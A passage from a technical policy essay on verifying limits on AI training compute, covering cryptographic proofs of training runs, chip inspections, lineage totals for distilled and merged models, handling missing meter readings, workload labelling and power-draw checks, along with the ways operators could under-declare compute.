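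Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant is an example of such a sum. In January 2003, government scientists reported that the plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than they had calculated. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reports that the government later corrected the gap to 59 kg and blamed a computational error. The corrected gap still exceeds seven significant quantities, although it averages less than 2.5 kg a year. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the IAEA remained confident that nobody had diverted any material.

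Unlike a fleet's lifetime total, the nuclear total counts only missing material, so a plant can honestly process tonnes of plutonium without using up any allowance. A compute rule could copy this by deducting verified permitted work from the lifetime total, as with a fleet limit.

Small errors in these deductions would build up over the years. An IAEA guide to designing reprocessing plants notes that errors tend to be a fixed percentage of the amount measured, so they grow with the size of the plant. If inspectors consistently overestimate the example fleet's permitted work by 1%, they can miss about 1.2×10^24 FLOP a year, which adds up to a forbidden run in eight years.

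The guide recommends adding surprise inspections and monitoring rather than relying on more and more measurement. Inspecting chips for traces of training, as Shavit proposes, could likewise reveal a slow run that the totals miss. Nuclear inspectors can weigh the plutonium again when the records don't balance, but nobody can remeasure last year's computing, so a lifetime total depends on the readings having been correct when the chips signed them.

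## Can a proof cap the compute of each training run?

Large AI companies need a claim that leaves out their work for customers. A per-run total does this by counting only the computing that went into one training run, even if the same chips were also serving customers at the time. The total is the same whether the run takes one month or two years, and splitting the run across a month boundary doesn't change it. Most compute laws limit roughly this quantity.

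A per-run limit is hard to prove because the statement has to define a run and the prover needs evidence of what the chips were working on. The limit also doesn't restrict the number of runs, so an operator with enough chips could train a hundred models of 9×10^24 FLOP each under a limit of 10^25 FLOP.

### What counts as one run

Training consists of many thousands of steps. In each one, the chips process a batch of data and slightly adjust the model's *weights*, or parameters. We can define a run as a chain of steps, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. Under this definition, a run doesn't end when the operator pauses for a month, moves to another data center or changes the data.

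The definition leaves open where a run may begin. This allows *run-splitting*, in which an operator declares a run finished after 9×10^24 FLOP and starts a "new" one from the finished weights. If every run had to start from random weights, the second run would count as part of the first, but so would every later adaptation of the model for law, medicine or customer service. Such adaptations are common, and Erben and colleagues note that companies now update their models so often that it is hard to tell a new model from a modified one.

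### Counting compute from a description of the run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have designed a proof that caps a run's compute without using chip counters. It calculates the compute from a description of the training and checks that the description is true.

The developer first commits to the run. It publishes a single *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data behind it:

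> h = H( H(specification) ‖ R(data) ‖ R(W0) ‖ H(claims) )

H is the hash function and ‖ joins its inputs. The specification lists every operation in a training step, along with the layer sizes, the number formats and how the machines exchange results. W0 is the set of initial weights. R is a *Merkle root*, a fingerprint of a long list that lets the list's owner later reveal one entry and prove it was on the list. The claims include the public limit B on total FLOP.

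The specification stays private because the verifier sees only its hash. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that zero-knowledge proofs of training usually hide the data and the model but not the training method, which developers often regard as a trade secret.

A test then ties the commitment to real machines. The verifier picks random examples from the committed data, and the developer performs one full training step on them and proves that the step followed the specification. The developer can't prepare a fake result because it doesn't know the examples in advance.

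During training, the chips compute Merkle roots of six intermediate results in every layer at every step. The developer publishes the roots in a chain, so it can't alter an early entry without changing all the later ones. A device on the cables between the machines independently hashes the traffic. Without these hashes, a developer could invent consistent records for a run that never took place.

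The verifier then chooses some steps to check. For each one, the developer reloads the saved weights, reruns the step and gives the intermediate numbers to a proof program. The program confirms that the numbers match the published roots and that the arithmetic is right. For each large matrix multiplication, it checks 4,605 random entries of the result. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is at most 0.99^4605, or about 10^-20. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, checking a sample makes the proof of one step about 82,000 times smaller.

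Finally, the proofs carry a running counter, where t now numbers the training steps:

> F(t) = F(t−1) + F_step(t), with F(t) ≤ B

F_step is the amount of computing that the specification implies for one step. Take the earlier model with 200 billion parameters and 7 trillion tokens, and suppose each step processes 70 million tokens. By the 6PD formula, a step takes 6 × 2×10^11 × 7×10^7 = 8.4×10^19 FLOP, and the whole run of 100,000 steps takes 8.4×10^24. With B at 10^25, the developer could continue up to step 119,047. The next step would break the inequality, so the developer could not produce a valid proof for it. (The counter is public, so it also discloses the run's progress.)

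The developer's commitments to the model and the data provide the evidence for P and D that a chip meter lacks. The drafter can also decide whether recomputed work counts, because F_step is calculated from a formula rather than measured.

### Three ways to under-declare a run

A developer that wants to exceed B has to make its run look smaller than it is. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider three ways to do this.

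A developer could train a larger model than it declared, but one well-placed check exposes either wider layers or extra ones. Wider layers change the shape of the Merkle tree of the initial weights, so the developer can't correctly open the weight that the verifier asks for. If there are extra layers, the recorded results of the last declared layer don't lead to the recorded corrections, and the network carries more traffic than the declared model needs.

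It could use more data. If the developer trains on α times as much data as it committed to, a fraction 1 − 1/α of the steps use data outside the commitment. The chance that Q random checks catch at least one of these steps is

> P(detect) = 1 − α^(−Q)

The verifier needs two checks for a 99% chance of detection if the developer used ten times the declared amount of data, seven if it used twice the declared amount, and 49 if it used 10% more than declared.

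A developer could run more training steps than it declared. The machines have to exchange results at every step, so the verifier can check for extra steps without cryptography by comparing the number of exchanges on the network with the length of the published chain.

These checks are cheap because they are specific. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that they would cost $15,000–25,000 for a $100 million run, compared with $7–14 million for 500 to 1,000 random proofs of full steps.

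But all three checks look for extra work inside the observed run, and a developer could do that work elsewhere and import the result. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues concede that a verifier that samples k of T steps has only about a k/T chance of catching a single false one, or 1% for 1,000 samples from 100,000 steps. One extra step hardly matters for a compute limit, but the developer could use a single false step to replace the weights with those of a model of the same shape that had trained for months on other chips. Every later step would then follow correctly from the substituted weights. To rule this out, a proof has to cover the link between every pair of consecutive steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe a recursive version that could do this, but don't consider it ready to deploy.

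### What the design would cost, and what it can't yet cover

The developer's estimated overhead is about 2–10% of the cost of training. Most of it comes from making the arithmetic exactly repeatable. Rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of addition, and chips normally add numbers in whatever order the numbers become available. Forcing a fixed order slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% in a test with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. Computing the Merkle roots should add 0.5–1.5%. A broad mix of proofs would add about 0.3%, although a single full-step proof would occupy 1,024 GPUs for seven hours.

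The total is far below the estimated overhead of about 500,000-fold that Baker and colleagues reported for earlier methods. But only the slowdown from repeatable arithmetic was measured in full training, and the test model was far smaller than the ones that matter. Nobody had demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of *backpropagation*, the part of a step that calculates how to adjust the weights, for a full language model in the chips' own arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest item on their agenda, because a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.

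The design also covers only the pre-training of *dense* models, which use all their parameters for every token. Some of the largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, are *mixtures of experts*, which select a small part of the network for each token as they run. Reinforcement learning is harder to cover because the model generates its own training data, so the developer can't commit to it in advance. The suggested remedy is to commit to the random seeds instead, so that the verifier can reproduce the generated text. Runs that span several data centers are another open problem. For now, the protocol would miss much of the computing behind a modern reasoning model.

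Hardware faults can also cause mismatches in an honest developer's run. Chips occasionally flip a bit without reporting an error, perhaps 100 to 1,000 times in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. If each fault affects a different one of 100,000 steps, a sample of 1,000 steps will include between one and ten faulty steps on average. A verifier that treats every mismatch as cheating could therefore accuse an honest developer, but tolerating a few mismatches could let some cheating go undetected.

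Some proofs of training that require less computation can't help enforce a compute limit. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes one that certifies how well the finished model performs on inputs chosen by an auditor. Because it covers only the finished model's performance, the computation it requires doesn't depend on the number of training steps, but it also doesn't show how many steps were run.

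### Snapshots and inspections

Shavit's inspection scheme dates from 2023, when zero-knowledge proofs of large training runs looked impractical. About once every ten days, a chip's firmware copies the part of the model in the chip's memory and stores a hash of the copy as a fingerprint for inspectors to look for. The firmware has to make the copies at random times, or the operator could swap in harmless weights just before each one.

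The developer keeps a *training transcript* of the settings, the order of the data and the weights at regular intervals. When inspectors find a hash of model weights on a chip, the developer must supply a transcript that produces those weights. Both sides then rerun short segments of the training on a neutral cluster that neither can use to leak secrets. If the segments match, the inspectors can work out the run's total compute from the transcript. Small runs need transcripts too, because a fragment of a model doesn't show how long its training lasted.

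The number of chips s that the inspectors must examine in each monitoring period is

> s ≥ [ log(1−p) / log(1 − (H/(a·T·C)) · (1 − e^(−f·T_m))) ] · (T_m/T)

Here p is the desired chance of detection, H the size of the run to detect, a the FLOP one chip can do in a day, T the run's length in days, C the operator's number of chips, f the number of snapshots per chip per day, and T_m the length of the monitoring period in days. The run needs a share H/(a·T·C) of the operator's chips, and each chip has a 1 − e^(−f·T_m) chance of saving at least one snapshot in the period.

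For a year-long run of 9.9×10^24 FLOP by an operator with 100,000 H100s, the share is 0.31%. With one snapshot every ten days and a 30-day period, the chance of a snapshot in each period is 95%. A 90% chance of detection then takes about 63 inspections per period, or the 771 a year mentioned earlier.

The limit is H FLOP, but the guarantee covers only runs of at least 2H. A snapshot from the first H FLOP is not evidence of a violation, because the developer might have stopped there legally. A run that ends just above H leaves almost no time to take an incriminating snapshot. In a run of 2H, any snapshot from the second half is evidence, because that half is above the limit. The verifier can put H/2 into the formula to catch runs of size H, but this requires more inspections and lowers the threshold for an incriminating snapshot to H/2. The running counter does not have this gap, because it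 stops exactly at B.

Pacing, which defeats a windowed limit, gains the operator very little here. Suppose a run uses a share b of the chips, and the operator stretches it k times longer on 1/k as many chips. Each inspection is k times less likely to hit one of them, but there are k times as many rounds of inspection:

> p(k) = 1 − (1 − b/k)^(k·s)

If the run originally used 20% of the chips and the inspectors chose s to give a 90% chance of detection, stretching the run to 100 times its original length lowers that chance to about 87%. Shavit found that the chance fell by less than 5% in every case tested, for runs up to 100 times longer. Spreading the run over more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely.

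The weak point of this scheme is the transcript. A developer may be willing to spend more on forging one than the original run cost, and researchers had already defeated some of the existing tests for forgeries. Shavit left designing a secure test as an open problem. One suggestion was to make developers commit to their settings and data before training, which is how the protocol of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues begins.

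### Splitting one run into several

Shavit also anticipated run-splitting and proposed that every run generate its initial weights from a short random seed with a known method. The verifier can repeat the calculation to confirm that the weights are fresh. The base protocol of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues commits to the initial weights, W0, but doesn't show where they came from, so the counter can start at zero with a model already trained with 9×10^24 FLOP. They plan a separate extension to prove the weights' origin.

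The rule should let a run start from either a verified seed or an earlier model's weights, because accepting only fresh weights would outlaw fine-tuning. A run that starts from a verified seed has F(0) = 0, and a run that starts from an earlier model's weights inherits that model's final count, so continuing to train a model under a new name doesn't reset its count.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe this kind of run-splitting as a loophole in the former US executive order. They would count fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because a significant gain in general performance (about 2%) appeared at 14.4%. This would exempt developers who make small adaptations. But if the rule applies to each round separately, eight rounds of 14% would more than double a model's compute without any of the added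 compute counting. A private proof doesn't need the exemption, because adding a small number to the counter takes almost no computation.

Inheriting the count is easy when one model continues directly from another. Developers also have less direct ways to reuse earlier training.

In *model expansion*, a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20–76% of the compute. The enlarged model's initial weights are neither random nor identical to the earlier model's, so the developer has to prove that it derived them by the declared method.

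*Merging* combines the weights of several trained models into one. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* cites the Japanese company Sakana AI, whose merged model scored better on benchmarks than the models it came from. Merging takes very little compute, so a per-run total for the merged model would be close to zero.

In *distillation*, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos put the compute saving at up to about tenfold. The student can start from random weights and pass the seed test, so its weights contain no evidence of the teacher. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* suggests that a company could keep a large teacher off the European market and sell only the student. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the compute of a distilled model now includes that of the original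 model as well as that of the distillation, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

Synthetic data can have the same effect as distillation. A teacher model may have generated a student's training text months earlier, for no particular student. Counting only the compute that generated the text leaves out the larger amount used to train the teacher, which in the earlier example would be about four times as much.

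### Adding up a family of models

A *lineage total* counts a model's own compute together with that of the models it came from. The simplest definition is recursive:

> L(m) = own(m) + the sum of L(p) over all parents p of m

Here own(m) is the compute used specifically for model m, including compute used to generate data for it. A parent is any model whose weights or outputs went into m. A model trained from random weights on human text has no parents, so its lineage total is its own compute.

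This definition counts some compute more than once. Suppose a developer trains a base model, makes one variant for programming and another for mathematics, merges the two, and distills the result into a student model. The limit is 10^25 FLOP, and the table gives all amounts in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Model | Parents | Own compute | Simple recursive total | Each ancestor once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
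| Base | none | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Programming | Base | 1.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Mathematics | Base | 1.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Merged | Programming, Mathematics | 0.1 | 15.1 | 9.1 |
| Student | Merged | 3.5 | 18.6 | 12.6 |

Each run is below the limit on its own. The simple recursion puts the merged model well above the limit because it counts the base model's compute twice, once through each variant. If a developer repeatedly makes two light variants of its latest model and merges them, the simple total doubles each time, and after four rounds it is 16 times too high.

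To avoid this, we can first collect the set of distinct ancestors and then add up their own compute:

> A(m) = {m} together with A(p) for all parents p of m
> L(m) = the sum of own(a) over all a in A(m)

The merged model now has a total of 9.1×10^24 and complies, while the student exceeds the limit at 1.26×10^25. This definition is better for a limit, but the total is harder to prove. The simple recursion needs only a single committed number from each parent. Counting distinct ancestors requires a committed list from each parent, and the proof must show that no model appears on the combined list twice and that none of the parents' ancestors is missing. The simple total is never lower than the correct one, so a developer whose models have an uncomplicated family tree can use it and skip the extra work.

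Even a correct lineage total is a rougher measure of capability than the compute of a single run. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* notes that different kinds of training add different amounts of capability per FLOP, but a sum counts every FLOP equally. A student model rarely learns everything its teacher did, but its total includes all of the teacher's compute. Pistillo and Villalobos also estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute to answer questions can usually replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute, and no training total includes that extra compute.

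### Open models and ancestors trained elsewhere

Many developers start from *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP, and a developer spends 6×10^24 improving gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5×10^24 to train. If gpt-oss-120B's training compute counts toward the limit, the total is 1.1×10^25, which is over the limit. If it doesn't count, the developer could add another 4×10^24, and the limit restricts only what each developer adds to the best model available for free.

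Counting the training compute of open-weight ancestors is more consistent with a limit on capability, but it can be harsh. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, fine-tuning gpt-oss-120B for an hour would violate it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids this with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. That limit should cover all the post-training a model has received since the original release. Otherwise, ten developers could each add 10^23 FLOP in turn.

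Proving descent from an open model is relatively easy because its weights are public. The verifier can keep a register of each open model's hash and assumed compute, and the developer proves that its W0 matches an entry. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the next proof, that a fine-tuned model came from a public starting model by a declared training procedure. The system trains only a small add-on to the model and takes 17 to 31 seconds to prove each step. The final check takes less than 0.2 seconds.

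Closed models from other companies are harder to handle. A seller could pass on a signed commitment to its model's lineage total, as cloud providers could for rented chips. But the buyer would need to know the committed number to complete its own range proof, and the seller may consider that number a trade secret. The seller could instead certify a rounded upper limit, such as 7×10^24 for a true total of 6.2×10^24. This would keep the exact total secret but use up slightly more of the buyer's allowance.

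Some ancestors will have no certificate, because their developers trained them before the rule existed or in a country that has not joined. The verifier could assign them a deliberately high compute estimate. For distillation, it could instead multiply the student's own compute by a fixed factor, in line with the tenfold saving that Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to consider. This requires no information about the teacher, but it would count the student in the table as using up to 3.5×10^25 FLOP, nearly three times its lineage total.

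A model's ancestry is hardest to trace through text, because a developer can commit to every document in its training data without knowing which model, if any, wrote it. Public web pages now contain the output of many chatbots, so a literal definition of a parent would make almost every new model a descendant of all of them. The definition needs a limit, and the Commission's exemption for public synthetic data is a reasonable one. Under that rule, a developer has to declare a teacher only if it obtained the teacher's outputs privately, and the proof can add up the compute of only the teachers the developer declares.

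## How does the verifier know that nothing was left out or mislabeled?

An operator can bring the total in a range proof below any limit by leaving readings out, because the proof covers only the readings that went into it. If the rule exempts some kinds of work, such as customer service, the operator can also label forbidden work as exempt. Lifland similarly divides the audit of a company's compute into checking that there is no compute beyond what the auditors can see, and checking that the compute they can see was used as the company reports.

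### Clauses that make a sum complete

The sum should cover a registry of chips that the verifier already holds, not a list that the operator supplies with each proof. The registry contains every chip's identity number and public signing key. Publishing the registry's Merkle root commits both sides to its contents, so nobody can later drop a chip without being noticed. But the commitment doesn't show that the registry was complete. The verifier needs sales records, customs data and inspections to check that. For example, the 4.5 million frontier chips that Epoch AI could not trace to an owner would be missing from every operator's registry.

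Security hardware on the chips could help. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, trusted processor. An operator could then prove that all the chips it bought for a data center are networked together there, so none has gone elsewhere. The time a chip takes to respond to a trusted landmark also limits how far the chip can be from that landmark, although this usually identifies only the country unless the landmark is close.

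The statement should also require exactly one reading for each registered chip in each hour. Each signed reading has to include the chip's number and the hour. Otherwise, the operator could submit the reading from an idle hour twice and leave out a busy one.

A missing reading may mean that the chip was off or that the operator withheld the reading. The verifier can tell which if the chip numbers its readings consecutively and remembers the last number through a power cut. Suppose reading 4,017 is followed 13 hours later by reading 4,018. The chip took no readings in between, so it was off, provided it can't compute without its meter. If the next reading is instead number 4,030, the chip took 12 readings that the operator has not handed over.

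The last clause counts every unexplained gap as full use. With R as the registry and c_max(u) as the most that chip u can do in an hour, the limit becomes

> Σ_{u in R} Σ_{t in w} x(u,t) ≤ B
> x(u,t) = c(u,t) if there is a valid reading
> x(u,t) = 0 if the sequence numbers show that the chip was off
> x(u,t) = c_max(u) otherwise

The verifier can apply this rule without the operator's help. It knows from the registry which commitments should have arrived, and it multiplies the product by g^c_max for each missing one. The rest of the proof stays the same.

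For an H100, c_max is 3.6×10^18 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. If the rule counts 8-bit operations equally, c_max has to be twice as high, because a chip with a missing reading may have been using the faster format.

If a chip never reports again, the verifier has no later sequence number with which to explain the gap. The chip may have broken, or the operator may have moved it to a secret site. If the verifier counts it as fully used until an inspector has collected it, the operator has a reason to hand over broken chips promptly.

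### What a 2% gap can hide

The example fleet of 10,000 H100s should produce 7.2 million readings in 30 days. Suppose 2% of them, or 144,000, are missing, and the other 98% show the usual 40% of peak. The table gives the fleet's total, in units of 10^24 FLOP, for each possibility of what the chips did in the missing hours.

| Chips in the missing hours | True total | Total if gaps count as zero | Total if gaps count as full use |
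|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 10.05 | 10.05 | 10.56 |
| Usual speed | 10.25 | 10.05 | 10.56 |
| Full speed | 10.56 | 10.05 | 10.56 |

Without the rule, the operator can hide 5.1×10^23 FLOP in the gap. That is 5% of the fleet's work rather than 2%, because the operator can choose to lose the busiest readings. In two months, the operator of the example fleet could hide 10^24 FLOP, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow for a training run. An operator with 100,000 H100s could hide 10^25 FLOP in the same time.

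Under the rule, the proved total is never below the true one. An honest operator that accidentally loses 2% of its readings while its chips work at their usual speed has to count 3% more compute than it used, which is a tolerable penalty for poor record-keeping. A rule that accepted up to 2% missing readings would be much worse, because every operator could plan to leave out the full 2%.

### From declared runs to "no forbidden run"

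For a large company, even a complete total is useful only after deducting permitted work. Petrie and colleagues describe a thorough form of this deduction, called *compute accounting*. The operator proves that each of its workloads contributed nothing to a forbidden run, and that the workloads add up to the full capacity of its data centers.

In this design, the trusted processor in each enclosure signs a receipt for each piece of work, recording its input data, output and number of operations. Processors can combine these receipts. If chips A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z FLOP to a result K, the combined receipt records a total of X + Y + Z FLOP. A shorter receipt certifies only that K took less than L FLOP. The processors can also certify that a chip was idle or offline. An operator that runs physics simulations could combine a month of receipts into one claim that its chips did no AI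 work.

Adding up to full capacity means accounting for unused cycles too, which make up 60% of the capacity of a fleet at 40% of peak. A complete set of meter readings makes this easier, because the workloads then only have to add up to the metered total, T. If the operator declares workloads that used d_1 to d_n FLOP, the unexplained remainder is

> U = T − (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_n)

The remainder could be a secret run, or it could be extra training for a declared one. If D is the largest declared training run, and no declared run continues another, the largest run that could have taken place on the fleet is D + U. The operator therefore has to prove

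> D + U ≤ H

where H is the size of the smallest forbidden run.

Suppose the example fleet's meters show 1.2×10^26 FLOP for a year, and the limit H is 10^25. The operator declares 1.07×10^26 for customers, training runs of 6×10^24 and 4×10^24, and 1.5×10^24 for small experiments. This leaves U = 1.5×10^24 unaccounted for. Even if all of it went into the larger run, that run would total 7.5×10^24, which is below H, so no forbidden run took place on these chips. The per-run proofs must separately show that the smaller run did not start from the larger one's weights, because together the two runs would reach the limit.

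The operator gains nothing by under-declaring its largest run, because any compute it leaves out of D is counted in U. It does gain by overstating how much compute harmless work used, so a statement for compute accounting must establish that permitted workloads used *at least* the declared amount. Enforcing a limit on a training run requires only an upper bound on that run's compute.

As with per-run totals, the verifier can still miss computing imported from elsewhere, for example when an operator presents it as training data. Petrie and colleagues think this problem can probably be solved.

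### Training declared as inference

Customer service is the largest entry in the example, so an operator would most likely hide training there. The customer service work is *inference*, which means running a finished model to get answers.

A stricter rule can make the label easier to check. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes schemes that would show that monitored chips ran only inference from permitted models. Any training on those chips, whatever its size, would be a violation. Such schemes could support a pause on all training, but they still need a way to account for undeclared computing. Lui warns against relying on them alone. Verifying that training stayed within agreed limits is arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue.

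An operator may be able to prove inference cryptographically. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a given response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. The current overhead is 70 to 95 times (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). This makes proving every response impractical, but proving one in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the computing. Even a proof for every response would cover only the declared work, so the verifier would still need the remainder U to know what else the chips did.

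Some work also counts as both inference and training. When a model generates answers during reinforcement learning, it is running inference, but those answers are then used for training. Customers' conversations can also become training data. Dean and Larsen's proposed log therefore has a field for each inference job that records whether its output feeds into training. A private statement needs to make the same distinction, or an operator could truthfully label most of a reinforcement-learning run as inference.

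### Re-running samples or auditing logs

Proposals from 2026 differ in the evidence they use to check labels. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assumes that the operator and verifier are rival states and relies on evidence captured outside the operator's software. The November proposals by Lifland and by Dean and Larsen for *verified compute allocation disclosures* start from the company's own logs.

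In MIRI's design, devices called network taps sit on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside. They hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the traffic itself and supplies a list of what each stretch of hashes represents, such as a reply to a customer or a file download.

The verifier later picks random stretches to check. The operator must enter the original data into an isolated set of computers inside its own facility. If the data are missing or don't match the hashes, the operator fails the check, just as a missing reading counts as full use. Otherwise, at least three separate systems, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, repeat the declared computation, compare results and release only a short verdict. They can repeat the computation exactly if the operator records details such as the chip type, the software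 versions and how many requests the chips processed together.

If a fraction p of the reports are false, n random checks find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, provided that checking a false report always exposes it. If 300 checks find nothing, the verifier can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the reports are false. With 3,000 checks, the bound is 0.1%. These numbers don't depend on the size of the fleet, and MIRI's overview presents this as an advantage. The advantage is smaller when the limit is set in FLOP, because 0.1% of a larger fleet's work is more computing. If the verifier samples in proportion to compute, it needs about 35 checks to have a 95% chance of catching 10^25 FLOP of mislabeled work in the example fleet's year. For a fleet of a million H100s, it needs about 3,700.

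An operator might try to send data around the taps, for instance by radio or over the power lines. According to the overview, such channels could realistically be kept below a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, moving the weights of a 200-billion-parameter model in 16-bit format would take about 100 years. Smaller secrets could still get out, and the taps need more engineering. David (in Somerville) expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down, and that tools of this kind would let them reopen.

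Dean and Larsen's log records the user, chip type, time, model and data for each job, where they apply. AI classifiers and human reviewers decide whether the job helped make AI more capable. In their example disclosure, 64% of a company's compute goes to such capabilities research, 19% to customers and 7% is idle. The company would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities research. If all 30 proved to be correctly labeled, the verifier could conclude with 95% confidence only that at most about 10% of that category was mislabeled, by the formula above.

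Dean and Larsen don't consider this basic version robust enough to verify a slowdown. With stronger auditing, they estimate that the error could fall to about 6% even if companies try hard to cheat. They worry most about misclassified research and about computing done outside the company. Both can happen without anyone explicitly lying, as staff stretch the definitions to meet a target. Dean and Larsen also say they are not very confident in any given detail.

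Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the rule. They discuss a cap of 15% on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. If the error is six percentage points of total compute, the true share could be 21%, still far below the 64% in their example. But for a company with a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could perform 10^25 FLOP in five days at 40% of peak. So the disclosures could verify a large shift in a company's priorities but not rule out a single forbidden run.

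MIRI's overview argues that totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the shares of training and inference, are not sufficient against covert AI development. That is clearly right for rules about which models may run and for what purpose. For a pure compute limit, a total is enough if its parts are labeled correctly, but checking the labels requires evidence about individual workloads. Re-computation is better evidence of what a job did, while a log with named users and projects is more useful for judging why someone ran it. Re-computation suits rival states better because they are unlikely to share such logs with each other.

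### Power as an outside check

Meters, receipts and logs all depend on equipment that the operator houses and often controls. A power meter on the supply cable is separate from the chips, and every operation uses energy. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computing such a meter could rule out.

The total energy E over a period is

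> E = r_d · C_d + r_h · C_h + E_0

Here C_d and C_h are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r_d and r_h are the average energy per operation for each, and E_0 is the energy used for everything else. The verifier knows only E and C_d, so the same energy reading is consistent with many values of C_h. On NVIDIA's A100, an older data-center chip, the energy per operation varied by a factor of 13.5 depending on the number format and by a factor of nearly 2 depending on the numbers being multiplied.

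Kimpson and colleagues express the largest amount of hidden computation that the reading can't rule out as a fraction of what the machine could do at peak speed in the declared number format. Each row of the table also includes the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden computing it can't exclude, worst case |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and that the declared work used the declared number format | 1.16 |
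| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as the language-model layers in the tests | 0.071 |
| The chip had a job in memory throughout, which narrows the range for E_0 | 0.059 |

The value can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. The 1.16 is a cautious upper bound that may not be reachable, but an experiment hid 0.41. The bound is highest when declared work uses 42% of the machine's capacity, almost exactly the example fleet's usual level. It falls to zero when declared work fills the machine, for the same reason that compute accounting works.

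The better results depend on strong conditions. Re-running the declared work helps very little unless the verifier knows the clock speed, and no method of reading it independently is ready to deploy. The 0.34 figure also assumes that the verifier's hardware uses nearly the same energy per operation as the operator's. All the measurements come from single A100s and their built-in energy counters, not from a meter outside a whole data center. The calculation assumes that the declared work ran, so it can't replace re-computation.

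If the fractions held for the example fleet, a hidden share of 0.059 would be enough for 10^25 FLOP in about 200 days, and a share of 1.16 would be enough in ten days. Power measurement is therefore a useful check against large frauds, such as meters that report half the true work, but it can't support a tight limit by itself.

The current a chip draws may be better evidence of what kind of work the chip is doing than of how much. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work (inference and idling). The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, even when the training was disguised. It also found all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds.

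The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so a verifier would have to look for patterns across many chips or use the alarms to choose which workloads to re-run. The reference recordings also have to be complete and correctly labeled. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the detector raised an alarm almost constantly during idle periods, so the mistake was obvious. But if the operator trains a model while making the recordings, the detector can miss hidden training later without raising any alarm on declared work. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recordings or re-run the computation to confirm what the chips were doing during them.

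## What does each claim reveal to the verifier?

Even if every proof is zero-knowledge, the verifier can learn something about the operator's business from the registries, signed commitments and lists of runs that make a total trustworthy. *Side disclosure* is whatever the verifier learns beyond the fact of compliance.

Side disclosure has four sources. The first is the public information in the statement, such as the limit and the list of chips. The second is the pass or fail result, which gives information about the hidden total. The third is the pattern that a series of results forms over time. The fourth is each proof's metadata, such as when it arrived, how long it took to make, how large it is and how many others came with it.

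### What zero knowledge leaves uncovered

Zero knowledge does not hide a statement's public inputs, and drafters differ in what they make public. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a proof system for language-model training, the declared architecture is a public input, so everyone who checks the proof learns the model's design. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues publish only a hash of their model's architecture.

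Zero knowledge doesn't hide the result either, because the proof is meant to convince the verifier of it. It also doesn't hide what a series of results reveals together. Ten flawless proofs about one total can place it in a narrow range, because the verifier learns that all ten statements are true.

The guarantee also mostly excludes metadata, because it covers the messages the prover sends and not the computer that produces them. Tramèr, Boneh and Paterson (2020) found in *Remote Side-Channel Attacks on Anonymous Transactions* that the time Zcash's software took to generate a proof depended on the secret amount of money in the transaction, so someone who could measure that time could learn about the amount.

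A more recent attack recovers the design of a secret AI model. In *ZKCache*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an ordinary program on the same processor as software proving the outputs of image-recognition models. The program measured only how the two competed for the processor's cache, its small fast memory. From this it identified the types of the model's operations with 98.6% accuracy and their settings with 93.2% accuracy, and in 83.3% of trials it recovered the exact structure of one of the two models tested. It did not recover the weights. A defense that makes different layers look alike increased running time by 53%.

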